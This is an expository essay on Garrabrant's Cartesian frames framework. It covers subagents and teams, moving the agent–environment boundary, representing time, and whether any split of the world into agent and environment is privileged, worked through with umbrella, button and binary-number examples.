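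Category theory already had a concept of part, the subobject, but it doesn't work for teams. It requires a single morphism from C to D in which g never merges two options and h reaches every column of C. This works for a commitment, where the columns stay the same. It fails for Alice and the button team because h can map the team's only column to just one of Alice's two. Garrabrant's definition can include the football player because it allows a different morphism for each thing the teammates might do.

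### Every subagent is a member of a committed team

The two kinds are enough to build every case. Garrabrant's decomposition theorem says that C ◃ D if and only if there is a frame K such that

C ◃× K ◃+ D.

In words, D's agent first gives up some of its options, which leaves K, and C's agent is then a member of K.

The proof uses the second definition of a subagent. Suppose C ◃ D. Then C ≃ D°(M) for some frame M whose worlds are the options of D. Some options of D may never appear in M's matrix, whatever C's agent and its teammates do. Deleting the rows for those options from D gives a frame K, so K ◃+ D.

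For the other step, let X be the set of M's agent options, Y the set of its environment options and Z the set of D's environment options. The entry of M for x and y is an option of D, and we let f(x, y, z) be the world in that option's row of D and column z. With X as the agent's options and Y × Z as the environment's, f gives D°(M), which is equivalent to C. With X × Y as the agent's options and Z as the environment's, f gives a frame whose rows are all rows of K, and every row of K appears at least once because K contains only the options that appear in M. Repeated rows make no difference up to equivalence, so this frame is equivalent to K. Both frames come from the same f, so C ◃× K.

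Conversely, suppose C ◃× K and K ◃+ D. Both relations are special cases of being a subagent, so every morphism from C to ⊥ passes through K, and its part from K to ⊥ passes through D. The whole morphism therefore passes through D, so C ◃ D.

The button shows both steps at work. Let the worlds record who pressed, and suppose Bob promises to press only if Alice doesn't. He may then step in when she holds back, or stay out of it altogether:

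| | Bob steps in if needed | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | Alice | Alice |
| Alice holds back | Bob | nobody |

Alice is a subagent of the original two-person team, but not a multiplicative one, because "both" is a possible world for the team and not for her. She isn't an additive subagent either, because she has two different columns and deleting rows from the team's single-column frame can't produce a second column. The intermediate frame K is the team after it has ruled out a double press, which leaves the options "only Alice", "only Bob" and "neither", and Alice is a multiplicative subagent of K.

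Garrabrant's example is a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football. When they choose football, the group makes a commitment, and Alice is then one member of the football team. She has different options from the Alice who would have played baseball, so the two need separate frames. He adds that the intermediate team may feel less natural in other cases, and the theorem guarantees only that one exists. The theorem makes the general relation easier to understand than its first definition did, though a reader could equally conclude that commitment and membership are the real concepts and "subagent" is a convenient name for their combinations.

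### Agents that overlap

Standard game theory begins with a list of players and gives each a separate set of strategies. Garrabrant objects that it therefore can't represent an agent that shares part of itself with another agent. For example, a football club and its goalkeeper can't both be players in the same game, because the goalkeeper's choices would appear twice.

The complaint applies only partly to cooperative game theory, which studies coalitions that may share members and compares what different coalitions can secure for themselves. But it builds those coalitions from a given list of individuals. A frame doesn't require such a list, so we can begin with the club and look for members, or begin with a member and split that person into a planner and whoever carries out the plan. Unlike a list of players, the same definition also covers a person before and after a promise.

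Social choice theory, which studies how to turn individuals' preferences into a group decision, is a closer comparison for some purposes. *Cartesian Frames* notes that frames describe what agents can do, while social choice theory deals with what they prefer. It also notes that a team can have different options from its members, while in social choice everyone ranks the same alternatives. The paper suggests that frames could help with the old question of whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. If the group is an agent with its own options, we can hold it to the same standard as its members, such as maximizing expected utility, once we add probabilities and utilities to the frames.

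Two teams can overlap without either being a subagent of the other. If Alice, Bob and Charlie each choose whether to press the button, and the worlds record who pressed it, there are eight possible worlds. The team of Alice and Bob and the team of Bob and Charlie each have a four-by-two frame over these worlds, with four joint choices for the team and two for the remaining person. Bob is a multiplicative subagent of both teams. Neither team is a subagent of the other, because only Alice and Bob's team can guarantee that Alice presses the button, and only Bob and Charlie's team can guarantee that Charlie does.

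We can compare these teams, but we can't use the tensor to combine them. The first team could make Bob press while the second made him hold back, and no world fits both choices. The tensor therefore has sixteen rows and no columns. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves that a tensor has no columns whenever one agent can ensure a property that the other can prevent. This includes combining an agent with itself, if it controls anything.

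An empty tensor is thus a sign that we have counted somebody twice, but this check works only if the worlds are detailed enough. When the worlds recorded only yes and no, Alice controlled nothing, and her frame was identical to Bob's apart from the labels. Combining Alice with herself at that level of detail gives the same two columns as combining her with Bob, so we can't tell from the result whether the team has one member or two.

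## How is the boundary moved, and how does that represent time?

We tested whether a set of columns gave a sub-tensor by moving Bob from the team into the environment and checking that Alice's frame came back. Garrabrant defines four operations that make moves like this on any frame. Committing deletes rows, and assuming deletes columns. Externalizing hands part of the agent's choice to the environment, and internalizing hands part of the environment's choice to the agent. Repeated externalizing also lets us represent an agent that acts, learns something and acts again, which we could not do with frames so far.

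### Deleting rows and columns

A list of rows to keep makes sense for only one frame, so Garrabrant also defines the operations using a property S, which makes sense for every frame over W. Commit_S(C) keeps the rows of C that lie entirely inside S, and Assume_S(C) keeps the columns that lie entirely inside S.

Let S be the property of having an umbrella, and take C2, whose agent sees the weather before deciding. Committing to S leaves only the row (ur, us). The agent could instead commit to not guaranteeing an umbrella, which leaves the other three rows. This is weaker than committing to have no umbrella, because two of those rows still include an umbrella in one kind of weather.

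Assuming "no meteor" in C3 deletes only the meteor column, which leaves C2 and restores the agent's control. The agent has the same four options as before. We have only narrowed the situations in which we check what it can guarantee, and a meteor can still arrive.

Garrabrant proves that Assume_S(C) is the tensor of C with 1_S, a frame whose agent has only one option and in which S always holds. Tensoring with 1_S gives the agent no new options. But S must also hold in the combined frame, so the only columns left are those where S holds whatever the agent does. Assuming S is the same as transposing the matrix, committing to S and transposing back, so committing needs no separate theory.

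Neither operation can move a choice across the boundary. No row of C1 lies inside "it rains", so an agent that commits to rain has no rows left. Both columns of C1 contain a world without an umbrella, so no columns are left if we assume that the agent has an umbrella. To treat the umbrella as given, we have to take the choice away from the agent.

### Moving a choice across the boundary

Let V be a partition of the worlds, such as the division into rainy and sunny ones. We externalize V in three steps:

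1. Put two rows in the same group if, in every column, they lead to worlds in the same part of V.
2. Let the environment choose a group as well as a column.
3. Give the agent one new option for each plan that names a row from every group.

If G is the set of groups and P is the set of plans, then

External_V(C) = (P, G × E, ⋆), where q⋆(b, e) = q(b)·e.

Here q(b) is the row that plan q assigns to group b. The agent no longer chooses which group its row comes from, but it still chooses the row within each group.

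Suppose we externalize the umbrella in C1. The umbrella differs between the two rows, so each row forms its own group and the agent has only one plan. The environment chooses both the group and the weather. The result is the single row (ur, us, nr, ns), which is C4, the bystander's frame, with its columns reordered.

In C5, the agent is the ruler, who chooses both the umbrella and the weather. If we externalize the weather, the rows ur and nr form a rainy group and the rows us and ns form a sunny one. A plan consists of one row from each group, so there are four plans. The agent chooses a plan and the environment chooses a group, which gives C2.

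Internalizing follows the same steps with rows and columns swapped. We group the columns that agree about V in every row. The agent chooses a group as well as one of its old options, and the environment needs a plan that specifies one column from each group. In C1 the two columns disagree about the weather, so each is its own group and the environment has only one plan. The agent can choose any combination of weather and umbrella, which gives C5.

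*Cartesian Frames* explains the groups and plans with a two-person team. One player picks a group, which narrows down what the team does. The other picks a function that completes the team's action for each group. Externalizing V gives the frame of the player who picks the function, and a companion operation, "externalizing mod V", gives the frame of the player who picks the group. Externalizing mod the weather in C5 produces the dual of C2, so the ruler divides into a person and the sky that the person watches. The tensor of those two frames is C5 again.

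We can divide a single person the same way, as in Shah's dinner example, by externalizing the decision whether to cook or eat out. The remaining agent has a recipe ready for one case and a restaurant for the other, and it follows the plan for whichever case the environment determines. Like every agent produced by externalizing, it is a multiplicative subagent of the original agent, here the diner.

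All four operations are idempotent, which means that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, after we externalize a choice, the remaining rows all agree about it in every column. They therefore form a single group, so externalizing the choice again changes nothing.

### Why the operations do not undo each other

*Cartesian Frames* introduces internalizing as "the inverse operation". It does move the choice in the opposite direction, but the two operations need not cancel out, as the umbrella frames show. All the results below hold up to equivalence.

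| Starting frame | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | internalize the weather | C5 |
| C2 | internalize the weather | C5 |
| C5 | externalize the weather | C2 |
| C1 | externalize the weather | C1 |
| C1 | externalize the umbrella | C4 |
| C2 | externalize the umbrella | C4 |

If we start from C1, internalize the weather and then externalize it, we get C2. The weather is back in the environment, but the agent can now see it. No definition of externalizing could recover both C1 and C2, because internalizing the weather turns both into C5, which doesn't record whether the person could see the sky. Externalizing gives C2, the frame in which the agent has a response for each kind of weather.

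Starting from C2, the same round trip leads back to C2. This gives a test of observation: an agent with at least one option can observe V exactly when internalizing V and then externalizing it returns the original frame, up to equivalence. (To observe a partition with finitely many parts is to observe each of its parts.)

The proof uses the sum and product of the previous section. If the agent can observe the weather, its frame is the product of a rainy half and a sunny half. Internalizing the weather lets the agent pick the half, which turns the product into the sum of the same two halves. Externalizing the weather turns the sum back into the product. Conversely, internalizing and then externalizing the weather always gives a product of this kind, whose agent can observe the weather. So if C is equivalent to the result, C's agent can observe the weather too.

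A property that the agent controls also fails the test. In each row of C1, the umbrella has the same value in both columns, so internalizing it changes nothing. Externalizing it then produces C4, which isn't C1.

If we reverse the order, externalizing the umbrella in C1 and then internalizing it, the agent again decides whether to carry one, but each of the environment's columns now specifies whether it rains for each decision. There are four columns, including one in which it rains exactly when the agent has no umbrella. In either order, the side that gives up a choice in the last step can then respond to that choice.

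Externalizing a property doesn't always make it observable. In C1, the agent has no control over the weather to give up, so externalizing the weather changes nothing, and the agent still can't observe it.

Garrabrant has suggested a weaker test that may be closer to the ordinary idea of observation. Under this test, an agent observes S if it can observe S in the original sense after we externalize S. The ruler in C5 then observes the weather, because externalizing the weather produces C2. The agent in C1 observes its own umbrella but still not the rain. This resolves the complaint that a ruler who decides whether it rains ought to know whether it is raining. However, the theorem that agents can't observe what they control no longer holds, because the weaker test measures what the agent could use in its other choices once it had made the choice about S.

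### Yosef, Zoe and a three-digit number

In Hutter's cybernetic model, an agent acts and perceives in numbered cycles. A Cartesian frame has no such cycles, but *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in Garrabrant's series, recovers them by externalizing the agent's earlier choices, so that they become part of the environment for its later choices.

Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe writes the second, and Yosef writes the third. The possible worlds are the eight numbers. Zoe can write 0, write 1, copy Yosef's first digit or write the opposite of it. Yosef chooses his first digit and a rule for the third, which may depend on what Zoe writes:

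| Yosef's first digit, then his rule for the third | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe reverses the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
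| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef cannot observe the second digit in this frame. The column where Zoe copies him contains both 000 and 110, which the column lemma rules out for an observable property. He does see Zoe's digit before he writes the third, but the definition of observation requires him to be able to use it when choosing the first digit as well.

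We therefore externalize the first digit. The top four rows form one group and the bottom four form another. A plan consists of one row from each group, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 plans. Each of the environment's new columns combines one of the two groups with one of the four old columns, which makes eight columns. Half of these are duplicates, because once the first digit is 0, copying it is the same as writing 0. The remaining four correspond to the possible first two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11.

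The resulting frame is 16 × 4, with one row for each way the third digit can depend on the first two. For example, the plan "copy Zoe after a 0, and write 1 after a 1" has the row (000, 011, 101, 111). Every combination is available, so Yosef can now observe the second digit. In general, an agent can observe V "after time T" if it can observe V in External_T(C), where T is the partition that groups histories according to what has happened by then.

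Yosef has more options after losing a decision because he now has to be ready for either first digit the environment might choose. In the original frame, he chose the first digit himself, so if he was going to write 0, he had no use for a rule about what to do after a 1. Two strategies that differed only in such a rule always led to the same number, so they counted as one row.

This construction assumes that Yosef remembers his first digit, but the original frame would be the same if he were going to forget it. He could still choose between two first digits and four ways to respond to Zoe, which gives the same eight rows. The forgetful Yosef who writes the third digit would have only four options, and he could observe Zoe's digit but not his own. He is also a multiplicative subagent of the original Yosef. But externalizing always produces the Yosef who remembers, just as it always gives C5's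 agent a view of the sky, so we have to write down the forgetful Yosef's frame separately.

### Less control, more observation

For a longer process, we take a sequence of partitions T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, each refining the one before it. T₀ puts all histories in one part, and Tₙ puts each history in its own part. In between, two histories are in the same part of Tᵢ if they agree about everything up to time i. Externalizing each partition in turn gives a sequence of frames, and each frame's agent is a multiplicative subagent of the agents before it.

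Each of these agents makes all the choices that remain from its time onwards. *Time in Cartesian Frames* regards this as a more natural notion than a momentary slice of a person. If we want a slice, we can take the teammate who, together with the later agent, makes up the earlier one. For Yosef, this teammate picks the first digit and leaves the rest to others.

Along such a sequence, controllable properties can only disappear and observable ones can only appear. Writing C_T for External_T(C), whenever i ≤ j we have

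Ctrl(C_Tᵢ) ⊇ Ctrl(C_Tⱼ) and Obs(C_Tᵢ) ⊆ Obs(C_Tⱼ).

The result about control follows from team membership. Let X be the set of the later agent's options, Y the set of the earlier agent's options between the two times, and Z the set of the environment's options. The earlier agent chooses from X × Y. If the later agent has an option x that ensures S whatever happens in Y and Z, the earlier agent can ensure S by choosing x with any element of Y. The same goes for preventing S, so the earlier agent controls whatever the later one controls.

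Suppose the earlier agent can observe S. To show that the later agent can too, we need, for any two of its plans p and q, a third plan that follows p if S holds and q if it doesn't. Each plan of the later agent assigns a row to every group b of rows that agree about events up to the later time. Each b lies inside a larger group of rows that agree about events up to the earlier time. The earlier agent has a plan that uses the row p(b) in that larger group and another that uses q(b) there. Because it can observe S, it also has a plan that follows the first if S holds and the second if it doesn't. Let r(b) be the row that this combined plan uses in the larger group.

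In every column, r(b) leads to the same world as p(b) or q(b). Those two rows agree about everything up to the later time, so r(b) agrees with them and belongs to b. We can do this for each b separately, and the rows r(b) together make a plan r that the later agent has. This plan follows p if S holds and q otherwise.

For Yosef, we can count the properties at each stage. There are 256 in all, since W has eight worlds:

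| Time | Rows and columns | Controllable properties | Observable properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the first digit | 8 × 4 | 162 | 2 |
| after the first digit | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| after the second digit | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| after the third digit | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |

The frame doesn't change when Zoe writes her digit, because Yosef makes no decision at that point. The frame after the first digit already describes Yosef as someone who will see the second digit before he has to use it. The stages therefore follow the agent's decisions rather than the passage of time. By the end, Yosef controls nothing and, in the formal sense, observes everything.

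*Time in Cartesian Frames* describes time as a kind of ritual in which the agent gives up control of the world and in exchange can condition on it. The theorem does not set a rate for this exchange or imply that every loss of control brings useful information. It also doesn't rule out forgetting. An agent that knows the weather in the morning and forgets it by the evening never observed it in Garrabrant's sense, because it couldn't use the weather in every remaining choice.

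Someone still has to supply the sequence of partitions. We knew from the story that Yosef moved first, but Garrabrant's larger aim was to infer time from the structure of the frame. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, he proposes looking at all pairs of partitions U and V such that some subagent could choose U while observing V. Yosef as a whole can choose the first and third digits while observing nothing, and the later Yosef can choose the third while observing the first two. How finely an agent can choose trades off against how finely it can observe, and Garrabrant thinks that the boundary of what is achievable "looks a lot like time". He leaves open what "choose" should mean.

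### Telling worlds apart or ruling them out

Suppose Yosef has written 0. We might now delete the four numbers that begin with 1, since none of them can occur any more. This leaves a smaller frame:

| Yosef's rule for the third digit | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| write 0 | 000 | 010 |
| write 1 | 001 | 011 |
| copy Zoe | 000 | 011 |
| reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 |

Garrabrant calls this the updateful view of time. As time passes, the agent eliminates possible worlds and plans only for those that are left. On the updateless view, which he prefers, all eight worlds stay in the frame and time only separates them from each other. The later Yosef is the agent with sixteen plans, whose plans also cover the branch where he wrote 1, even though he actually wrote 0. His frame is the product of the small frame above and the corresponding one for numbers that begin with 1.

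We can describe a single observation in either way. If we treat C2 as the product of its rainy and sunny halves, the agent of the rainy half plans as though sunny worlds did not exist. But C2 is also the tensor of two agents who each decide about the umbrella in only one kind of weather. This is the one who decides for rain:

| | rain | sun, with umbrella | sun, without umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
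| carry it if it rains | ur | us | ns |
| leave it if it rains | nr | us | ns |

Sunny worlds are possible for this agent, but its choice doesn't affect them. Its teammate's frame is the same with rain and sun swapped, so the teammate decides only what happens when it is sunny. Both are multiplicative subagents of the agent in C2. The agent of the rainy half isn't a subagent of C2's agent, because every row of C2 contains a sunny world and no row of the rainy half does.

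Both descriptions give the same frame when the agent can observe the weather exactly. Garrabrant expects them to differ when it can do so only approximately, as with the forecast that is wrong one day in a million. On the updateful view, an agent that hears "rain" and deletes every sunny world will occasionally delete the world it is in. On the updateless view, the part of the agent that acts on a forecast of rain has a very small effect on sunny worlds. The updateless view seems a better starting point for a theory of partial information, but frames contain no probabilities, so they can't yet express how small the effect is.

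The order of decisions can also differ from the order on a clock. In a puzzle called agent simulates predictor, an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then has to act. But its choice helps determine whether it receives that proof. Garrabrant would like to say that the agent's decision about how to respond to a proof comes before the proof in "logical time". The full proof then couldn't be a true input for the agent, just as an agent in a frame can't observe what it controls. He presents frames as a step towards such an account, but has not worked one out.

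Keeping every world makes the theory hard to combine with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone may be unsure whether the millionth digit of π is even, although only one answer is consistent with mathematics. A frame that keeps every world would need one for each answer, including the impossible one. Garrabrant calls the theory "a very updateless ontology" and lists combining it with logical uncertainty as a major open problem.

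### Does less detail do the same work as more time?

A property can become observable without any change in the original agent. The prime-testing machine of *Functors and Coarse Worlds* can observe whether its number is prime once we stop recording whether it is hot, and Yosef can observe Zoe's digit once we externalize his own. Garrabrant suspected that a single definition might cover both cases.

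A commenter on *Time in Cartesian Frames* replied with what they called "something suggestive of a negative result". Suppose we relabel every cool world as the corresponding hot one, instead of deleting the temperature from the description. This has the same effect as ignoring heat, but the result is still a frame over the original set of worlds, so we can compare it with the frames produced by externalizing. The relabelled frame contains only four worlds. Externalizing never changes which worlds appear in a matrix, because every row of the old frame is part of some plan in the new one. Any frame we get by externalizing part of the machine's decision therefore still contains all eight worlds. Equivalent frames contain the same worlds, so none of them is equivalent to the relabelled frame.

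The argument is correct, but it depends only on the number of worlds, so it would apply to any relabelling that removed a world from the matrix, even one that made nothing observable. It shows that the two methods produce different frames, but not whether they can make the same property observable.

In this example they can. Suppose we externalize whether the machine runs hot and, if it stays cool, which answer it gives. The four hot strategies form one group, and each of the two cool strategies forms its own. The machine then has four plans, one for each hot strategy:

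| Plan for running hot | prime, hot | not prime, hot | the four cool cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| work it out, answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PAC, NIC, PIC, NAC |
| work it out, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH | PAC, NIC, PIC, NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH | PAC, NIC, PIC, NAC |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH | PAC, NIC, PIC, NAC |

The last heading stands for four columns whose entries are the same for every plan. In the two hot columns, the plans contain every combination of responses to a prime and a nonprime number. The machine can therefore observe whether the number is prime, although the worlds still record the temperature.

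Coarsening merges the machine's cool strategies with hot ones, while externalizing keeps them distinct and treats the decision whether to stay cool as already made. The machine then observes the number in the useful sense if it has decided to think, but only in the trivial sense if it is cool, like the agent who "observes" the meteor.

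## Does the framework show that no split is privileged?

We turned C1 into C4 by externalizing the umbrella, and into C5 by internalizing the weather. Taking the dual puts the weather in the agent's place. These frames all describe the same four worlds and satisfy the definition, which might suggest that the facts don't single out any of them. That is the strongest claim about the boundary in the opening section.

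### The argument for yes

Any function from A × E to W is a Cartesian frame, whatever A and E stand for, and every frame has a dual. No definition in the theory marks one frame as more correct than another. So if the theory includes everything that matters to the boundary, no split is privileged.

The umbrella worlds show how much freedom this gives us. The strictest splits are those in which each of the four worlds appears exactly once, and there are eight of them if we ignore the names and order of the rows and columns. In the table, "match" is the question of whether the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains, so the answer is yes in ur and ns.

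| The agent settles | The environment settles | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | rain | (ur, us), (nr, ns) |
| rain | umbrella | (ur, nr), (us, ns) |
| match | rain | (ur, ns), (nr, us) |
| rain | match | (ur, nr), (ns, us) |
| umbrella | match | (ur, us), (ns, nr) |
| match | umbrella | (ur, ns), (us, nr) |
| everything | nothing | (ur), (us), (nr), (ns) |
| nothing | everything | (ur, us, nr, ns) |

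To check the count, we can start with the 24 ways to write four different worlds into a two-by-two grid. Swapping the rows or the columns doesn't change the split, so each split appears four times, which gives six two-by-two splits. The worlds can also form a single column (C5) or a single row (C4), for a total of eight. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, lists the four factorizations of a four-element set, three of them two-by-two and one trivial. Each gives two splits, depending on which side is the agent.

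The first split in the table is C1 and the second is its dual. In the third, the agent chooses whether its umbrella matches the weather. It controls {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, but it can't guarantee that it has an umbrella or that it goes without one. C1's agent can guarantee either of those but not a match. The third split's rows are the last two rows of C2, so it describes someone who can see the sky and has committed to basing the umbrella choice on the weather.

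Morphisms do rank some of the eight splits by strength. C4's agent is the weakest and C5's is the strongest, but no morphism connects any two of the six splits in between. A morphism between two of those six would require them to have the same worlds in their rows and the same worlds in their columns, which would make them the same split. Strength is also a poor guide to correctness, because always choosing the strongest agent would mean treating a person with an umbrella as also controlling the weather.

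A stronger argument is that renaming the worlds can turn any of the six two-by-two splits into any other. For instance, exchanging the names us and nr turns C1 into its dual. So no criterion that depends only on the pattern of entries in a matrix can single out one of the six. This proof also covers any definition added to the theory later, as long as it doesn't depend on what the worlds are.

The number of splits, eight in the umbrella example, depends mainly on how many worlds there are. The football example with Ana, Ben and their opponents has eight worlds, and the same counting gives 1,682 splits: 840 with two rows, 840 with four rows, and the two extremes. If we added a snowy world to the four in the umbrella example and required it to appear, only the two extremes would remain, although nobody's power over the umbrella or the weather would have changed.

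### What the theory leaves out

Frames contain no probabilities or goals, and they don't describe the mechanism by which an option leads to a world, so they couldn't be used to rank the splits even if some really were privileged. Geometry has a similar limit. We can record positions equally well in rotating and non-rotating coordinates, and geometry gives no reason to choose one over the other. But the difference shows up once we consider forces, as when water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from geometry alone that nothing really rotates.

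The argument for answering yes therefore depends on its last step, which assumes that the theory leaves out nothing relevant. The mathematics proves that we can describe many splits, but it leaves open whether one of them is best for every purpose or whether the facts single one out.

Garrabrant's later work suggests that he didn't think Cartesian frames had ruled out a privileged split. He went on to develop finite factored sets, a theory that infers the order of variables from probabilities. Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, recalls that this was largely an attempt to discover "the one true underlying factorization". *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* gives the example of a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient and then reasons from a "wrong factorization" of the situation.

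By 2022 he had come to doubt that there is one true factorization, but his reasons came from outside the framework. A gene, a meme or an algorithm has no obvious physical boundary, and *Boundaries vs Frames* suggests that we may need several frames for such things at once, with no single factorization underneath them all. It also predicts that frames built around "informational organisms" like these will become more predictive than frames built around physical ones. If some frames predict better than others, they aren't all equally good, even if no single frame is best in every case.

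### What a column implies

What would have happened if the agent had chosen differently also depends on which split in the table we use. *Boundaries vs Frames* observes that dividing the world into agent and environment lets us treat the environment as a function from the agent's choice to the world, which gives us our counterfactuals. Each column is one such function.

In C1, the rain column is (ur, nr), so if an agent carrying its umbrella in the rain had left it at home, it would still be raining. In the split where the agent determines the umbrella and the environment determines the match, the "match" column is (ur, ns), so if the agent had left its umbrella at home, it would have been sunny.

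Suppose the person can't see the sky before deciding, and the weather doesn't depend on the umbrella. Then all four splits that involve "match" are wrong, because in two of them the weather responds to the umbrella and in the other two the umbrella responds to the weather. The remaining splits, C1, its dual, C4 and C5, are exactly the ones we get by assigning the person's decision and the weather each to either the agent or the environment.

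*Boundaries vs Frames* makes this distinction in general terms. A boundary, as the paper uses the term, sorts a given set of objects into an inside and an outside, while a frame factors the set of possible states. Every boundary gives a frame, but most frames don't come from a boundary. The football example has three things to sort (Ana's choice, Ben's choice and the opponents' choice), so only 2³ = 8 of the 1,682 splits come from boundaries.

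Facts about what depends on what can therefore rule out nearly all the splits the definition allows. But the agent could still be the person, the weather, both together or neither, and our original problem was to choose among these.

People disagree about whether there are such facts. If the frame supplies the counterfactuals, we have nothing to check it against, and the odd split in which leaving the umbrella at home brings out the sun is merely unhelpful. If the clouds and umbrellas determine the counterfactuals, whichever frame we use, that split is false. The second view seems right to me for the weather, because we could leave the umbrella at home on randomly chosen days and see whether it rains less. Newcomb's problem is harder, because randomizing the agent's choice would interfere with the prediction. *Boundaries vs Frames* adds that objects given to us in advance could also be the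 wrong ones, and that physics looks less tidy the deeper we go into it.

### Adding probabilities

Could statistics do what the bare matrix can't? Here is an invented example. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3 and the agent carries an umbrella with probability 0.8, independently of the weather. The four worlds then have these probabilities:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.24 | 0.56 |
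| no umbrella | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The probability of a match is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. We can now test whether the two factors in each of the three two-by-two factorizations are independent. For two yes-or-no questions, checking one combination of answers is enough, and in each pair below both answers are yes only in the world ur.

| Factors | Probability of ur if they were independent | Actual probability of ur |
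|---|---|---|
| umbrella and rain | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| match and rain | 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.114 | 0.24 |
| umbrella and match | 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.304 | 0.24 |

Only umbrella and rain pass, so the figures distinguish between factorizations that the frames treated alike. They don't identify which factor is the agent, because independence is symmetric, so C1 and its dual both pass. C4 and C5 also pass, but trivially, because one side of each has only one option.

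Suppose instead that the agent carries the umbrella with probability 0.5. The probability of ur falls to 0.15, and the probability of a match becomes 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5. Since 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, match and rain are now independent, as are umbrella and rain. If rain is neither certain nor impossible, match and rain are independent exactly when the umbrella has probability 0.5. Shah works through a similar case in the Alignment Newsletter, with three bits of which any two determine the third. If biased coins generate two of the bits, exactly one pair is independent. Shah regards the fair coin as an accidental exception. It may be accidental, but people do toss coins to make decisions, and with one fair coin the independence test no longer picks out a single pair.

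A worse problem appears when the agent has some information. Suppose it follows a forecast that is right with probability 0.8 in any weather. The worlds ur, nr, us and ns then have probabilities 0.24, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.56. The umbrella is no longer independent of the rain, because the agent carries it more often when it rains. The only pair that passes the test is match and rain, since 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the probability of ur. This factorization is therefore unique, but neither of its factors is the agent's decision. The umbrella matches the rain exactly when the forecast is right, and the agent doesn't choose whether it is.

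So the independence test finds separate sources of variation, which need not be agents. It also requires us to view the agent from outside and treat its choice as one more event with a probability. The probabilities that *Cartesian Frames* recommends adding cover only the environment's options. They would let us say that an agent maximizes expected utility while leaving its choice free, but the test also needs probabilities for the agent's choices.

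### What holds wherever we draw the line

Garrabrant hoped to separate the features of agency that survive a change of description from those that don't. The results so far allow a partial answer, which depends on the kind of change:

| | Repeating rows or columns | Describing worlds in less detail | Moving the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which properties the agent controls | no change | no change, if both descriptions can express the property | can change |
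| Which properties the agent observes | no change | can gain some but not lose any that the coarse description can express | can change |
| No property is both controlled and observed, if the environment has an option | holds | holds | holds |

A law connecting control and observation holds in every frame, but no particular property of the umbrella worlds is controllable in all eight splits, since the bystander in C4 controls nothing. Because the law holds in every frame, it doesn't support the claim that one split is privileged. It doesn't count against that claim either, since frames that share the law can still differ in how well they suit a particular purpose.

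Some comparisons between splits also hold whichever split we choose. A team controls whatever one of its members controls, provided the others have at least one option each. If we disagree about whether Ana or her team is the agent, we can still agree that moving Ben out of the agent won't give it control of anything new. We can use the theory to work out how the answer changes when the line moves, and I think this is the better reading of Garrabrant's hope. It is useful even if there is a right place for the line.

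### Is the choice found or assumed?

The definition of a frame treats whatever is in the agent's place as free to choose among its options, but does not require that it be able to choose anything. *Cartesian Frames* quotes Jeffrey's description of an act as something the agent can make true "if he pleases", and nothing in the matrix corresponds to that condition. For example, the weather is in the agent's place in the dual of C1, and it can make it rain in the sense that one of its rows contains only rainy worlds, even though the weather has no preferences.

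Shah defends the assumption by making it conditional. A frame shows what agency looks like "from the inside", and it is appropriate if we are already modelling some part of the world as capable of making choices. This is a reasonable defence of using frames, but it doesn't help the argument that no split is privileged, because the condition may hold for some parts of the world and fail for others. The facts would then at least rule out some agents.

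Someone who thinks that no split is privileged could reply that the condition never strictly holds in a deterministic world. The laws and the starting state produce only one history, so we add the other cells of the matrix ourselves, and the facts can't contain a correct way to divide alternatives that they don't contain. But a deterministic chess program still differs from the weather in a relevant way. It works out what would follow from several moves, compares the results and plays one of the moves, and we can find that process by reading the program. No such process selects between rain and sun. If choosing is a process of this kind, it can be a fact about the machine even in a deterministic world, and the frame omits it because the frame omits all mechanism.

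### The atmosphere again

The most obvious objection to treating all frames equally is that many of them describe nothing we would call an agent. Shah's atmosphere, from the opening section, is the standard example:

| | the ice sheets melt | the ice sheets stay |
|---|---|---|
| the atmosphere traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| it doesn't | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it. As Shah notes, it controls nothing, because there is no outcome it can both ensure and prevent. But excluding the atmosphere as an agent for that reason would also exclude the person in C3, who controls nothing because a meteor may prevent them from ever being born.

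The exclusion also depends on how we describe the climate. Shah mentions a more detailed set of worlds, YY, YN, NY and NN, in which the first letter records whether the atmosphere traps sunlight and the second whether the ice melts. The atmosphere's rows are then (YY, YN) and (NY, NN), and it controls whether sunlight is trapped. This is the matrix of C1 with the worlds renamed, so any test that uses only the pattern of entries must give the atmosphere the same result as a person deciding whether to take an umbrella.

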